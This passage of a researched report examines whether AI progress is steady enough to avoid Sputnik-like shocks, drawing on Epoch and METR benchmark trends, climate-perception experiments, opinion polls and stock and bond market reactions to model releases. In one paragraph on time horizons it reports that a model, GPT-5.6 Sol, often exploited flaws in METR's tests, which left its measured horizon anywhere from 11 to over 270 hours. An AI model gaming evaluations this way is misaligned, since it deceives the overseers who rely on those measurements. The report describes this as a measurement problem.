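| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 163.4 | −6.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | about 166 | about +3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 168 | +6 |

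Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend. Its score was at the very top of Epoch's 90% prediction interval for that week, which ran from roughly 164 to 174. The comparison is approximate because Epoch drew the trend from September data, using a different statistical procedure from the one it now describes.

The index also at least partly supports the premise that many firms advance together. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 times since March 2023 that the record passed from one laboratory to another. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 by 17 November, eight days after Fable's release. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about five months behind the trend. But the lead was shared unevenly, with OpenAI setting ten of the thirteen records up to June 2026.

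The speed of progress has been less steady than the small steps suggest. Before reasoning models, the best score rose by only about 6 points a year. When o1-mini appeared, it was 4 points above that trend, or about eight months ahead. Extending the trend from September 2024 would have given a forecast of about 146 for November 2026, 28 points too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents its method partly as a way to detect such accelerations, but the method can detect one only after models have started to depart from the old trend.

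### Time horizons

METR measures progress in human working time, a unit that is easier to picture. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long each task takes. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50%.

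A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone, since models usually finish much faster. A model with that horizon may still fail at some two-hour jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

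The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and recently about every four. By early 2026 the best models could complete nearly all of METR's tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports results from a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week of human work and the doubling time at 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows about tenfold every year.

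Models did worse on tasks that required judgement and whose answers no program could check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make individual horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

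Cheating can affect the results even more. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited flaws in the tests. METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

Time horizons can also mislead as a unit of measurement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A model could seem to improve sharply between 3 and 30 minutes without becoming much more capable.

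### Where Mythos Preview stood

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the general public, is hard to place on either trend. Epoch's list does not include it. METR added an early version to its list on 8 May, but warned in the same update that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, and doubling every four months from there gives about 20 hours by May. A model exactly on trend would therefore have been beyond the range of the test, and METR could not have distinguished it from a model far above the trend.

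Fable 5, the first version that Anthropic released to everyone, came out about two months later and allows a rough estimate of where Mythos Preview stood. If Mythos Preview was already as capable in April as Fable 5 was in June, it was about 3 points above Epoch's trend, or two to three months ahead, and well inside the prediction interval.

Some later evidence suggests a bigger departure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a chart of Anthropic's models that identifies the unreleased ones by number. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and guessed which models belonged to the Mythos family. The points fitted a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR argues that a jump alone would not explain them. This reading is uncertain because it relies on dprkay's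 guess and a small number of points, but if it is right, Mythos was a larger step than the public index can show.

### Why single tests jump

Scores on some individual tests have risen much faster than the combined measures. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch's mathematics benchmark. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

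Epoch's formula shows how steady progress can produce such jumps. The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at 140 points | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 150 points | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |
| Time needed at 14 points a year | 2.5 years | 11 months |

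The best index score rose from 147.5 in July 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's 169. With a slope of about 0.31, that 21.5-point rise is enough to lift a score from 5% to 97.6%. For the Remote Labor Index, the rise in the best score over its first year and a slope of about 0.14 have the same effect. Neither result therefore requires a sudden jump in general ability. The calculation does not prove that progress was steady, because a slope can be found to fit any two scores.

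The same arithmetic limits what an informed observer can predict. When every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, the results contain little information about the slope. A forecaster in July 2025 who knew exactly how far the index would rise by September 2026 would have predicted a Tier 4 score of 23% using WeirdML's slope and 83% using ARC-AGI's. So even if the trend in general ability is perfectly predictable, people can be unsure when a particular ability will arrive, and a government is more likely to worry about a particular ability, such as breaking into computer networks.

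The scoring rule also affects how smooth progress looks, which was the central issue in the 2022–2023 dispute over "emergent abilities". Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, one of which gave credit only for answers that exactly matched the correct one. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the same models improved smoothly at arithmetic. They also made image-recognition systems appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough rule.

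Partial credit does not remove every jump. If a benchmark's problems are all about equally hard, scores will tend to rise steeply however generous the marking, because models that can solve one problem can soon solve most of the others.

### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looked for real jumps in other technologies in its *Discontinuous Progress Investigation* (2020). It examined nearly forty trends, such as building height and explosive power, and measured each jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. Ten events each clearly produced more than a century of progress. They include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and the first intercontinental ballistic missile, which carried a payload across an ocean far faster than any aircraft. The group found another 53 jumps that were smaller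 or less certain.

About a third of the trends had at least one of the very large jumps. AI Impacts acknowledges that this overstates the base rate, because it looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps. By comparison, o1-mini was eight months ahead of the earlier trend and Fable 5.2 was five months ahead of the current one. But measuring jumps in years of progress sets a high bar for a field that moves this fast, and a gain that arrives a few months early could still matter a great deal to a bank or an army.

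The ballistic missile also shows that a jump need not come as a surprise, since the CIA had been following the Soviet programme.

### What users, experts and companies can see

Everyday use reveals only part of AI's progress, though the argument from gradual progress assumes that people follow AI because they use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds that for most household purposes Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's cheaper model. On the Remote Labor Index, however, Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as Opus 5.5, which got about 21%. The difference appears in long, difficult work that few customers ask for. Anthropic reports that during testing Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, results that few people could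 judge for themselves.

The public also gets a restricted product. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and only approved organisations can use Mythos. So ordinary users cannot see the abilities most likely to alarm a government.

Experts can misjudge a trend that they know well. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. The record was then about five hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the forecast already seemed "much too conservative", because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. The Opus 4.6 estimate was very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, but in November GPT-6 Astra reached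 a time horizon of a working week, close to the top of Cotra's expected range. Small disagreements about the rate of progress soon lead to very different forecasts. A time horizon of five hours in late November 2025 would grow to about 18 hours by late December 2026 if it doubled every seven months, and to about 48 hours if it doubled every four.

AI companies see their models before anyone else does and control what outsiders learn about them. When METR studied Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

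Companies also see more of their models' weaknesses. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At an 80% success rate, time horizons projected from Epoch's index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. These results are compatible with METR's trend because tidy benchmark tasks differ from messy research work, but they mean that an insider may be less impressed than someone who has only seen the charts.

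The faster a company's models are improving, the more progress its head start conceals. The table assumes first that private progress matches the public trend and then that it is twice as fast, as METR thinks it may be at Anthropic. The last column uses the public trend and ARC-AGI's slope.

| Head start | Hidden points at 14 a year | Hidden points at 28 a year | Private model's score when the best public model scores 50% |
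|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 2.3 | 56% |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 7 | 68% |
| 6 months | 7 | 14 | 81% |
| 12 months | 14 | 28 | 95% |

If a company's unreleased model is three months ahead of the best public one, the hidden progress is larger than the usual step between one public record and the next. With a six-month lead, it is larger than any step between the thirteen records. If the company then released or demonstrated the model, outsiders would see several steps at once, even though its staff had watched each one.

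### Trends and political reactions

None of these measurements can predict how a government will react. Epoch's index does not measure how dangerous a model is. A gain of 5 points might come mostly from better mathematics or mostly from better hacking, and officials would care about the difference.

Reactions to AI have not followed the index closely either. DeepSeek-R1, which prompted talk of a new Sputnik moment, was below the trend and 3 points behind o1, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. GPT-5 was almost exactly on the trend, yet it disappointed many people. The Soviet missile test of August 1957 and the launch of Sputnik would also be close together on any chart of rocket performance, but people reacted to them very differently.

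## Experiments and surveys on how people notice gradual change

In a well-known story, a frog that would jump out of hot water stays in a pan as the water is slowly heated to boiling. If people respond to AI the same way, steady progress will never alarm them, however far it goes. Climate researchers have tested this idea on people, since warming is also gradual.

### Getting used to unusual weather

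Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how long people keep remarking on unusual weather. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts by 12.8 million people in the continental United States from March 2014 to November 2016, and counted the posts about weather in each county each week. They compared these counts with how far local temperatures had departed from their 1981–1990 average, both that week and over the previous 15 years. Temperatures had changed much more in some places than in others, so the researchers could see whether people still commented on unusual weather after years of it.

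People posted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season, but the increase shrank as the unusual weather recurred. After about five years of unusual cold, people no longer posted more during another cold week. The increase seemed to shrink even faster for hot, humid weather, though the researchers had less data on it. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, with the weather two to four years earlier mattering most.

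The researchers also measured mood from the wording of posts that did not mention the weather. Uncomfortable temperatures lowered mood, and still did after five to ten years, so people had stopped remarking on the weather but had not adapted to it. In a simple first test, county-level belief in climate change also tracked departures from the recent baseline, even after the researchers controlled for total warming since the 1980s. This is only a correlation, but it fits the premise that people revise their view of a threat when events differ from what they expected.

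AI progresses too fast to go unnoticed against a baseline of this length. Warming over a few years is small compared with ordinary year-to-year variation. Moore and colleagues calculate that even in a high-emissions scenario for this century, about a quarter of years would be colder than people had come to expect. AI's time horizons, by contrast, double within months, so people would have to update their expectations just as quickly to stop being surprised. Frequent users may do so, but other people's beliefs will lag behind the facts.

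### Frozen lakes and temperature graphs

Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, looked for a way to make gradual warming more noticeable. They told American participants about a fictional town with cold winters, where people traditionally skated on the lake. One group saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other saw a chart that showed only whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the two data sets to have equally strong trends.

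People who saw the lake chart rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw the temperature graph, according to SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. With records from five real lakes, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7. The lake group also thought temperatures had risen more, although they had not seen any temperatures.

Across 799 participants, the difference in perceived impact was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). A typical person in the lake group therefore gave a higher rating than about two-thirds of the temperature group. The effect is moderate, and people who saw the smooth graph were not indifferent, since they rated the impact at 6.6.

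In follow-up experiments with 398 people, the researchers asked whether participants could see a point where the pattern clearly changed. Of those shown the lake chart, 73% saw one, compared with 56% of those shown the temperature graph, and the lake group agreed more closely on the year. In both groups, people who saw such a break rated the impact of climate change higher. The researchers conclude that yes-or-no data create an "illusion" of sudden shifts. In *Informing the Boiling Frog*, they acknowledge that the lake chart may also take less effort to read and that people may feel an emotional connection to the lake. They leave the question of whether such charts lead anyone to act to future research.

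### Warnings about thresholds

Telling people that a threshold lies ahead seems to do much less. In *Tipping points ahead?*, Formanski, Pein and colleagues (2022) randomly divided 381 people, nearly all German, into four groups. One group read that the climate would change continuously and watched a straight line rise across a graph. Another read that it would change abruptly once warming passed certain thresholds, and watched a curve that grew steadily steeper. A third read only general facts about climate change, and the fourth read nothing. All four groups then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

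| What participants saw | Likelihood of abrupt change | Perceived risk of climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold warning and steepening curve | 5.57 | 5.67 |
| Continuous change and straight line | 4.81 | 5.64 |
| General facts only | 4.49 | 5.62 |
| Nothing | 4.79 | 5.62 |

The threshold warning made people think abrupt change was more likely, by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the straight line, but it did not make them more worried. The results for perceived risk were about 81 times more probable if the four versions made no difference than if they did.

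The experiment may have been a weak test. The graphs had no dates, and the text mentioned no specific danger, such as the loss of the Greenland ice sheet. Most participants were women, most were in their twenties, and the group as a whole was already worried about the climate. Vivid depictions have sometimes had more effect. Formanski and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people became more concerned after watching *The Day After Tomorrow*, a disaster film about abrupt climate change, though follow-up studies gave inconsistent results.

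### What would count as a crossed line in AI

The Epoch Capabilities Index is like the temperature graph, because few people could say what a rise from 169 to 174 points means. Whether an AI system can break into a bank's network without human help is more like the frozen lake. The answer is yes or no and anyone can see why it matters, so it is as easy to understand as Sputnik was.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement in AI look sudden. The lake experiments suggest that people will also think more has changed when they see all-or-nothing results. A government that receives a continuous score every month may therefore react less than one that hears once that an AI system has done something it could not do before.

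The comparison with AI is imperfect. Participants saw eighty winters on one chart, with freezes gradually becoming rarer, whereas a government would usually face a single event. People can also easily agree on whether a lake has frozen, but they disagree about where the important thresholds in AI are, as they did over whether o3 was AGI. If they dispute a threshold, they are unlikely to agree on when the change happened.

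The German experiment also gives a reason to distinguish forecasts from demonstrations. A company that predicts dangerous hacking abilities within a year may convince people that a jump is coming without making them more worried. A demonstration might worry them more, since they can respond to something that has already happened. Moore and colleagues similarly suspect that people get used to storms, floods and wildfires less easily than to average temperatures. However, the lake and German experiments used different graphs, questions and participants, so comparing them cannot show that timing explains the different results.

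### Polls before and after Mythos

Polls that repeat the same question can show whether any event in AI has changed public opinion abruptly. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) contains one of the most useful series, on how American adults feel about the increased use of AI in daily life.

| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
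|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew's 2021 question used slightly different wording, but the only large change came later. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, the share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI was almost the same as a year earlier. By the summer of 2023, seven months later, it had risen by 14 points. Pew's data cannot show whether one event caused the rise or whether people changed their minds as they tried chatbots and read about them.

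Since then the answers have hardly changed, although the best score on Epoch's index rose by about 25 points between September 2024 and June 2026 alone. People did not become comfortable with AI as they got used to it, which counts against the frog story, but they did not become more concerned as it became more capable either.

Pew's yearly survey shows no sign of a jump in concern about AI after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Concern was 2 points higher that June than a year before, which is within sampling error. But Pew asks about AI in daily life, and someone could be alarmed by a model that finds security flaws without feeling any differently about that. A yearly survey could also miss a scare that faded within weeks.

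Quinnipiac University polled Americans closer to the events. In March 2026, a few weeks before the Mythos announcement, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). Quinnipiac had already described views of AI as souring. When it asked again in September, after public warnings about rogue AI agents, the figures were 53% and 34% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*). If either Mythos or the September warnings shocked the public, the shock did not noticeably change answers to this question, or its effect did not last.

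In the same Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Gallup found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Surveys this far apart cannot show whether these increases were gradual or sudden.

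Answers to questions about extreme risks may also have changed more than answers to questions about daily life. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov titled its report on another poll that month *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). YouGov surveys people who signed up to its panel. Roser excludes such polls from his comparison because they can be badly biased, but a constant bias would not produce a rise. Conservatives' answers barely changed, so party politics may explain as much of the increase as any event in AI.

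By the autumn of 2026, many Americans were worried enough about AI to want the government to act. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But a Sputnik-like shock also needs a datable event, and there is no evidence of one in 2026 in the answers to repeated survey questions. AI was also not the public's most urgent concern. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) finds that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in October.

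### Why officials may react differently

These polls and the climate experiments studied members of the public, who don't receive the private briefings that senior officials do. Briefings can make a shock less likely by keeping officials up to date, or more likely by showing them a capability that the public cannot see. In 1957 Donald Michael found more trauma in Washington than among ordinary Americans. The response to Mythos may have been similar, since financial officials reacted urgently while the public's answers to Pew and Quinnipiac polls hardly changed. Steady poll results are therefore weak evidence that officials are calm.

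Climate change also involves no rival power, so a chart of a frozen lake gave people no reason to fear that a hostile country had pulled ahead. That fear was much of what alarmed Americans about Sputnik. The experiments may therefore underestimate how strongly people would react if China were the first to cross a threshold in AI.

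## How financial markets reacted to AI releases

The shares of AI companies and their suppliers have moved sharply several times since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and government bonds may have moved as well. These moves seem at odds with the assumption, in the argument from gradual progress, that AI progress is already priced in. That assumption is based on investors having better reasons than most people to keep up with AI, because they lose money if their beliefs lag behind the facts.

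### What "priced in" means

A share's price depends on what investors think the company could earn and how likely they think each outcome is. Suppose a company is worth $120 a share if its next AI model succeeds and $100 if the model disappoints, and investors think success has a 90% chance. The share should trade at about $118. Even an impressive model would then add only $2, because investors have already priced in most of the gain, while a disappointing one would take away $18. So prices can move a great deal even when investors expect steady progress, either because progress falters or because investors learn of something they had not considered, such as a new competitor.

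An event study measures how prices move in a short window around a dated event, compared with what they would normally have done. Economists usually estimate the normal movement from the share's past relationship with the whole market:

abnormal return = *R* − (*a* + *bM*)

Here *R* is the share's return on a given day, *M* is the market's return, and *a* and *b* come from earlier months of trading. If *a* is zero and *b* is 1.5, the share should fall 3% on a day when the market falls 2%. If it falls 5%, its abnormal return is −2%. Economists add up the abnormal returns over the window and average them across many events, so unrelated news tends to cancel out.

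The method can mislead if other important news regularly arrives at the same time, or if investors learn of the event before or after its official date. An average reaction near zero would not prove that investors had foreseen every release, since good and bad surprises could offset each other. An average well above or below zero means that investors either kept making the same mistake or were earning a reward for taking a risk.

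### ChatGPT and firm values

The earliest evidence comes from the release of ChatGPT. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) estimated how exposed each listed American company's workforce was to generative AI, then tracked a portfolio that bought shares in the most exposed companies and bet against the least exposed. The portfolio gained 5% in the two weeks after the release. A later version, *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024), put the gain at 0.44% a day and found a stronger effect for companies with more data of their own. Changes in these companies' hiring and profits after the release suggested that AI was replacing labour.

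Investors seem to have reacted faster than the public. Public concern about AI had barely changed in Pew's December 2022 survey, which was under way when those two weeks ended. But this is a single event, and other news that favoured the same companies could explain part of the gain. It also happened before most investors had thought much about generative AI, so it cannot show whether they have priced in later progress.

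### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

The releases of two Chinese open-weight models provide a better test. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026) compared the market's response to R1 in January 2025 with its response to Moonshot's Kimi K3 eighteen months later.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 20 January 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
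| Change measured between market closes on | 24 and 27 January | 15 and 17 July |
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not available | −35.1% |

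The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies suffered. R1 was remarkable mainly for its low price. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also said training the underlying model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, compared with outside estimates of $79 million for GPT-4. If good models were that cheap to train and run, AI companies might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed, so chipmakers lost the most.

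Kimi K3 brought no such news about costs. A standard set of tests cost 29% less to run on it than on GPT-5.6 Sol, but more than three times as much as on some slightly weaker models. Taboga attributes the market reaction to investors learning of another credible supplier selling at roughly the going price. Zhipu and MiniMax, which had been selling the leading open-weight models, therefore lost the most. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, which also develop AI models but have other large businesses, fared much better. Futures contracts tied to OpenAI and Anthropic fell 5.0% and 1.8%, though these contracts trade on cryptocurrency exchanges and may be unreliable.

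Taboga warns that these are raw price changes rather than estimates of the models' effects. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, investors were also reassessing semiconductor shares in general, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. These events could have made the falls larger or smaller, so the figures don't set an upper limit on the models' effects. The two 1.5% falls are also not directly comparable, because the R1 figure covers one trading day and the K3 figure covers two.

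Nvidia's fall is nevertheless too large to treat as an ordinary market movement. Even if its shares normally moved twice as much as the S&P 500, the formula above would give an expected fall of about 3% and an abnormal return of −14%. A large surprise in AI was therefore still possible more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

Both models scored below the trend on Epoch's index, so neither was a leap in capability. Investors were surprised by the cost of AI in one case and, if Taboga is right, by the strength of competition in the other, so even someone who had predicted the index perfectly could have lost money on Nvidia or Zhipu.

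Investors may also have drawn the wrong conclusion from R1. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. As AI became cheaper, people used much more of it. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many models, weekly use grew from about half a trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026.

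### The week before the reaction to R1

DeepSeek released R1 on a Monday, but most of the fall in share prices came the following Monday. Although American markets were closed for a public holiday on the release date, investors had four more trading days that week to react. The model and its prices were already public, and DeepSeek had published its estimate of the training cost in December, in a paper on the underlying model. According to Taboga, investors reacted only after figures on the model's popularity and analyses by outsiders had circulated.

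Posts on the social network Bluesky followed a similar pattern. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) counted mentions of DeepSeek in 17 groups of users, including AI researchers, economists and marine biologists. Mentions rose slightly shortly after the release in the groups closest to AI, such as AI researchers, computer scientists and engineers. The other groups stayed largely quiet until 27 January, when Nvidia's shares fell and newspapers covered the story widely. In most groups, activity peaked between 1.3 and 1.6 days after that date.

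The Bluesky data are not a fully independent measure of the delay. Huynh and colleagues chose 27 January as their reference date partly because of the market reaction, and many of the posts may have been about falling share prices. The early rise among specialists is more informative because it came before share prices fell. It suggests that people who understood the model noticed it at once, while investors and the wider public took a week.

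By contrast, markets reacted to Kimi K3 almost immediately. Investors may have learned from R1 to watch Chinese releases more closely, although two cases are too few to establish this. The delayed reaction to R1 in 2025 does show that markets can take time to price in public information.

### Twenty-nine releases by leading companies

R1 and K3 attracted attention because shares fell so far, so they may be unrepresentative. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) studied 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI between April 2024 and March 2026, along with 36 events from other developers. It used OpenRouter's records to measure how fast AI use grew each week. A company counted as highly exposed if its shares had tended to beat the market in weeks when AI use grew quickly. The study then compared the most exposed fifth of companies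 with the least exposed fifth.

The table shows how much more the highly exposed companies' shares returned. The adjusted figures remove the returns such shares would normally earn given their size, profitability, recent performance and similar traits.

| Period | Leading developers, raw | Leading developers, adjusted | Other developers, raw | Other developers, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release day and next trading day | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
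| Release day and next five trading days | 1.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The raw gain of 1.7% is statistically strong, but the adjusted gain of 0.9% is significant only at the 10% level, and two other standard adjustments give a gain of about 0.7% that could easily be chance. The longer window matters especially for R1 because Nvidia's collapse came after the two-day window but within the six-day one, counting from the first trading day after R1's release.

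Exposed companies also began to outperform before the release date, perhaps because investors had heard about the models or expected them. They outperformed in weeks without a major release too, so much of their gain built up gradually. Their average advantage was 0.60% a week over the whole period and 0.34% when Borri and colleagues left out the weeks in which leading developers released models.

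The two-year advantage has two possible explanations. Investors may have repeatedly underestimated how much AI would help these companies. Or the shares may be riskier, and investors earned a higher return for taking that risk, which would be compatible with accurate expectations. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. Its measure of exposure is also unusual, since retailers score highest on average and technology companies score close to zero. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and much of that share comes from software developers.

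Averages also hide large losses in particular industries. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) looked at several events early that year, including one on 24 February that suggested AI agents could speed up the modernisation of business software. Shares fell most among the service companies whose revenue this threatened most directly. Trading roughly doubled both among those companies and in a comparison group whose shares did not fall as much. The result is exploratory, but it fits the pattern after R1 and K3, when investors reassessed particular kinds of business.

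### Bond yields

Government bonds provide a different kind of evidence, because their payments do not depend on any company's profits. A bond's yield is the annual return from buying it now and holding it until the government repays it. When more people want to buy bonds, bond prices rise and yields fall.

In standard theory, people have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to cause human extinction, so they buy fewer bonds and yields rise. Greater uncertainty lowers yields because people save more as a precaution.

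*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that bond yields fell around AI releases. The paper's July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025 and models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields on some long-term American bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, expected general AI to arrive sooner.

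The timing of the reaction is hard to determine because the main tests use windows of 31 or 61 trading days around each release. Thirty 31-day windows total 930 days, but the whole period contained only about 760 trading days, so many windows overlap. To handle this, Andrews and Farboodi assumed that the effects of overlapping releases add together. They then repeated the analysis 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates. After they corrected for having tested many bonds, the fall was statistically significant in the shorter window (p = 0.039) but not in the longer one (p = 0.132).

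It is even harder to say what investors believed. In the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the annual probability of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points. Both readings are odd, since the releases were mostly good news about AI progress. The implied changes are also very large. Over 30 releases, the first would lower expected annual growth by about 1.5 points, unless opposite movements at other times offset it.

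Other economists think yields could fall while investors become more optimistic. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes Caleb Maresca, who built a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe assets falls to almost zero. In such models the gains from AI go mainly to people who own shares, and the people whose savings determine bond yields expect to consume less. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a blog post written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, also questions the pessimistic interpretation. Good news about AI may improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi cannot decide between these explanations, and conclude only that investors seem to take the possibility of a transformed economy seriously.

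The measured effect also depends on which releases are studied. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined 47 models, 23 of them open-weight. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 points around the typical closed release and rose by about 0.1 points around the typical open one, so the overall effect was close to zero. Björkegren found that the response did not differ meaningfully with a model's capability or with whether Metaculus forecasts moved earlier or later, which conflicts with the newer results from Andrews and Farboodi. Open and closed releases may differ because investors expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, or because release dates coincide with other news. If yields do respond to releases, investors are learning something from them, but no one has shown what they are learning.

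### The share falls of autumn 2026

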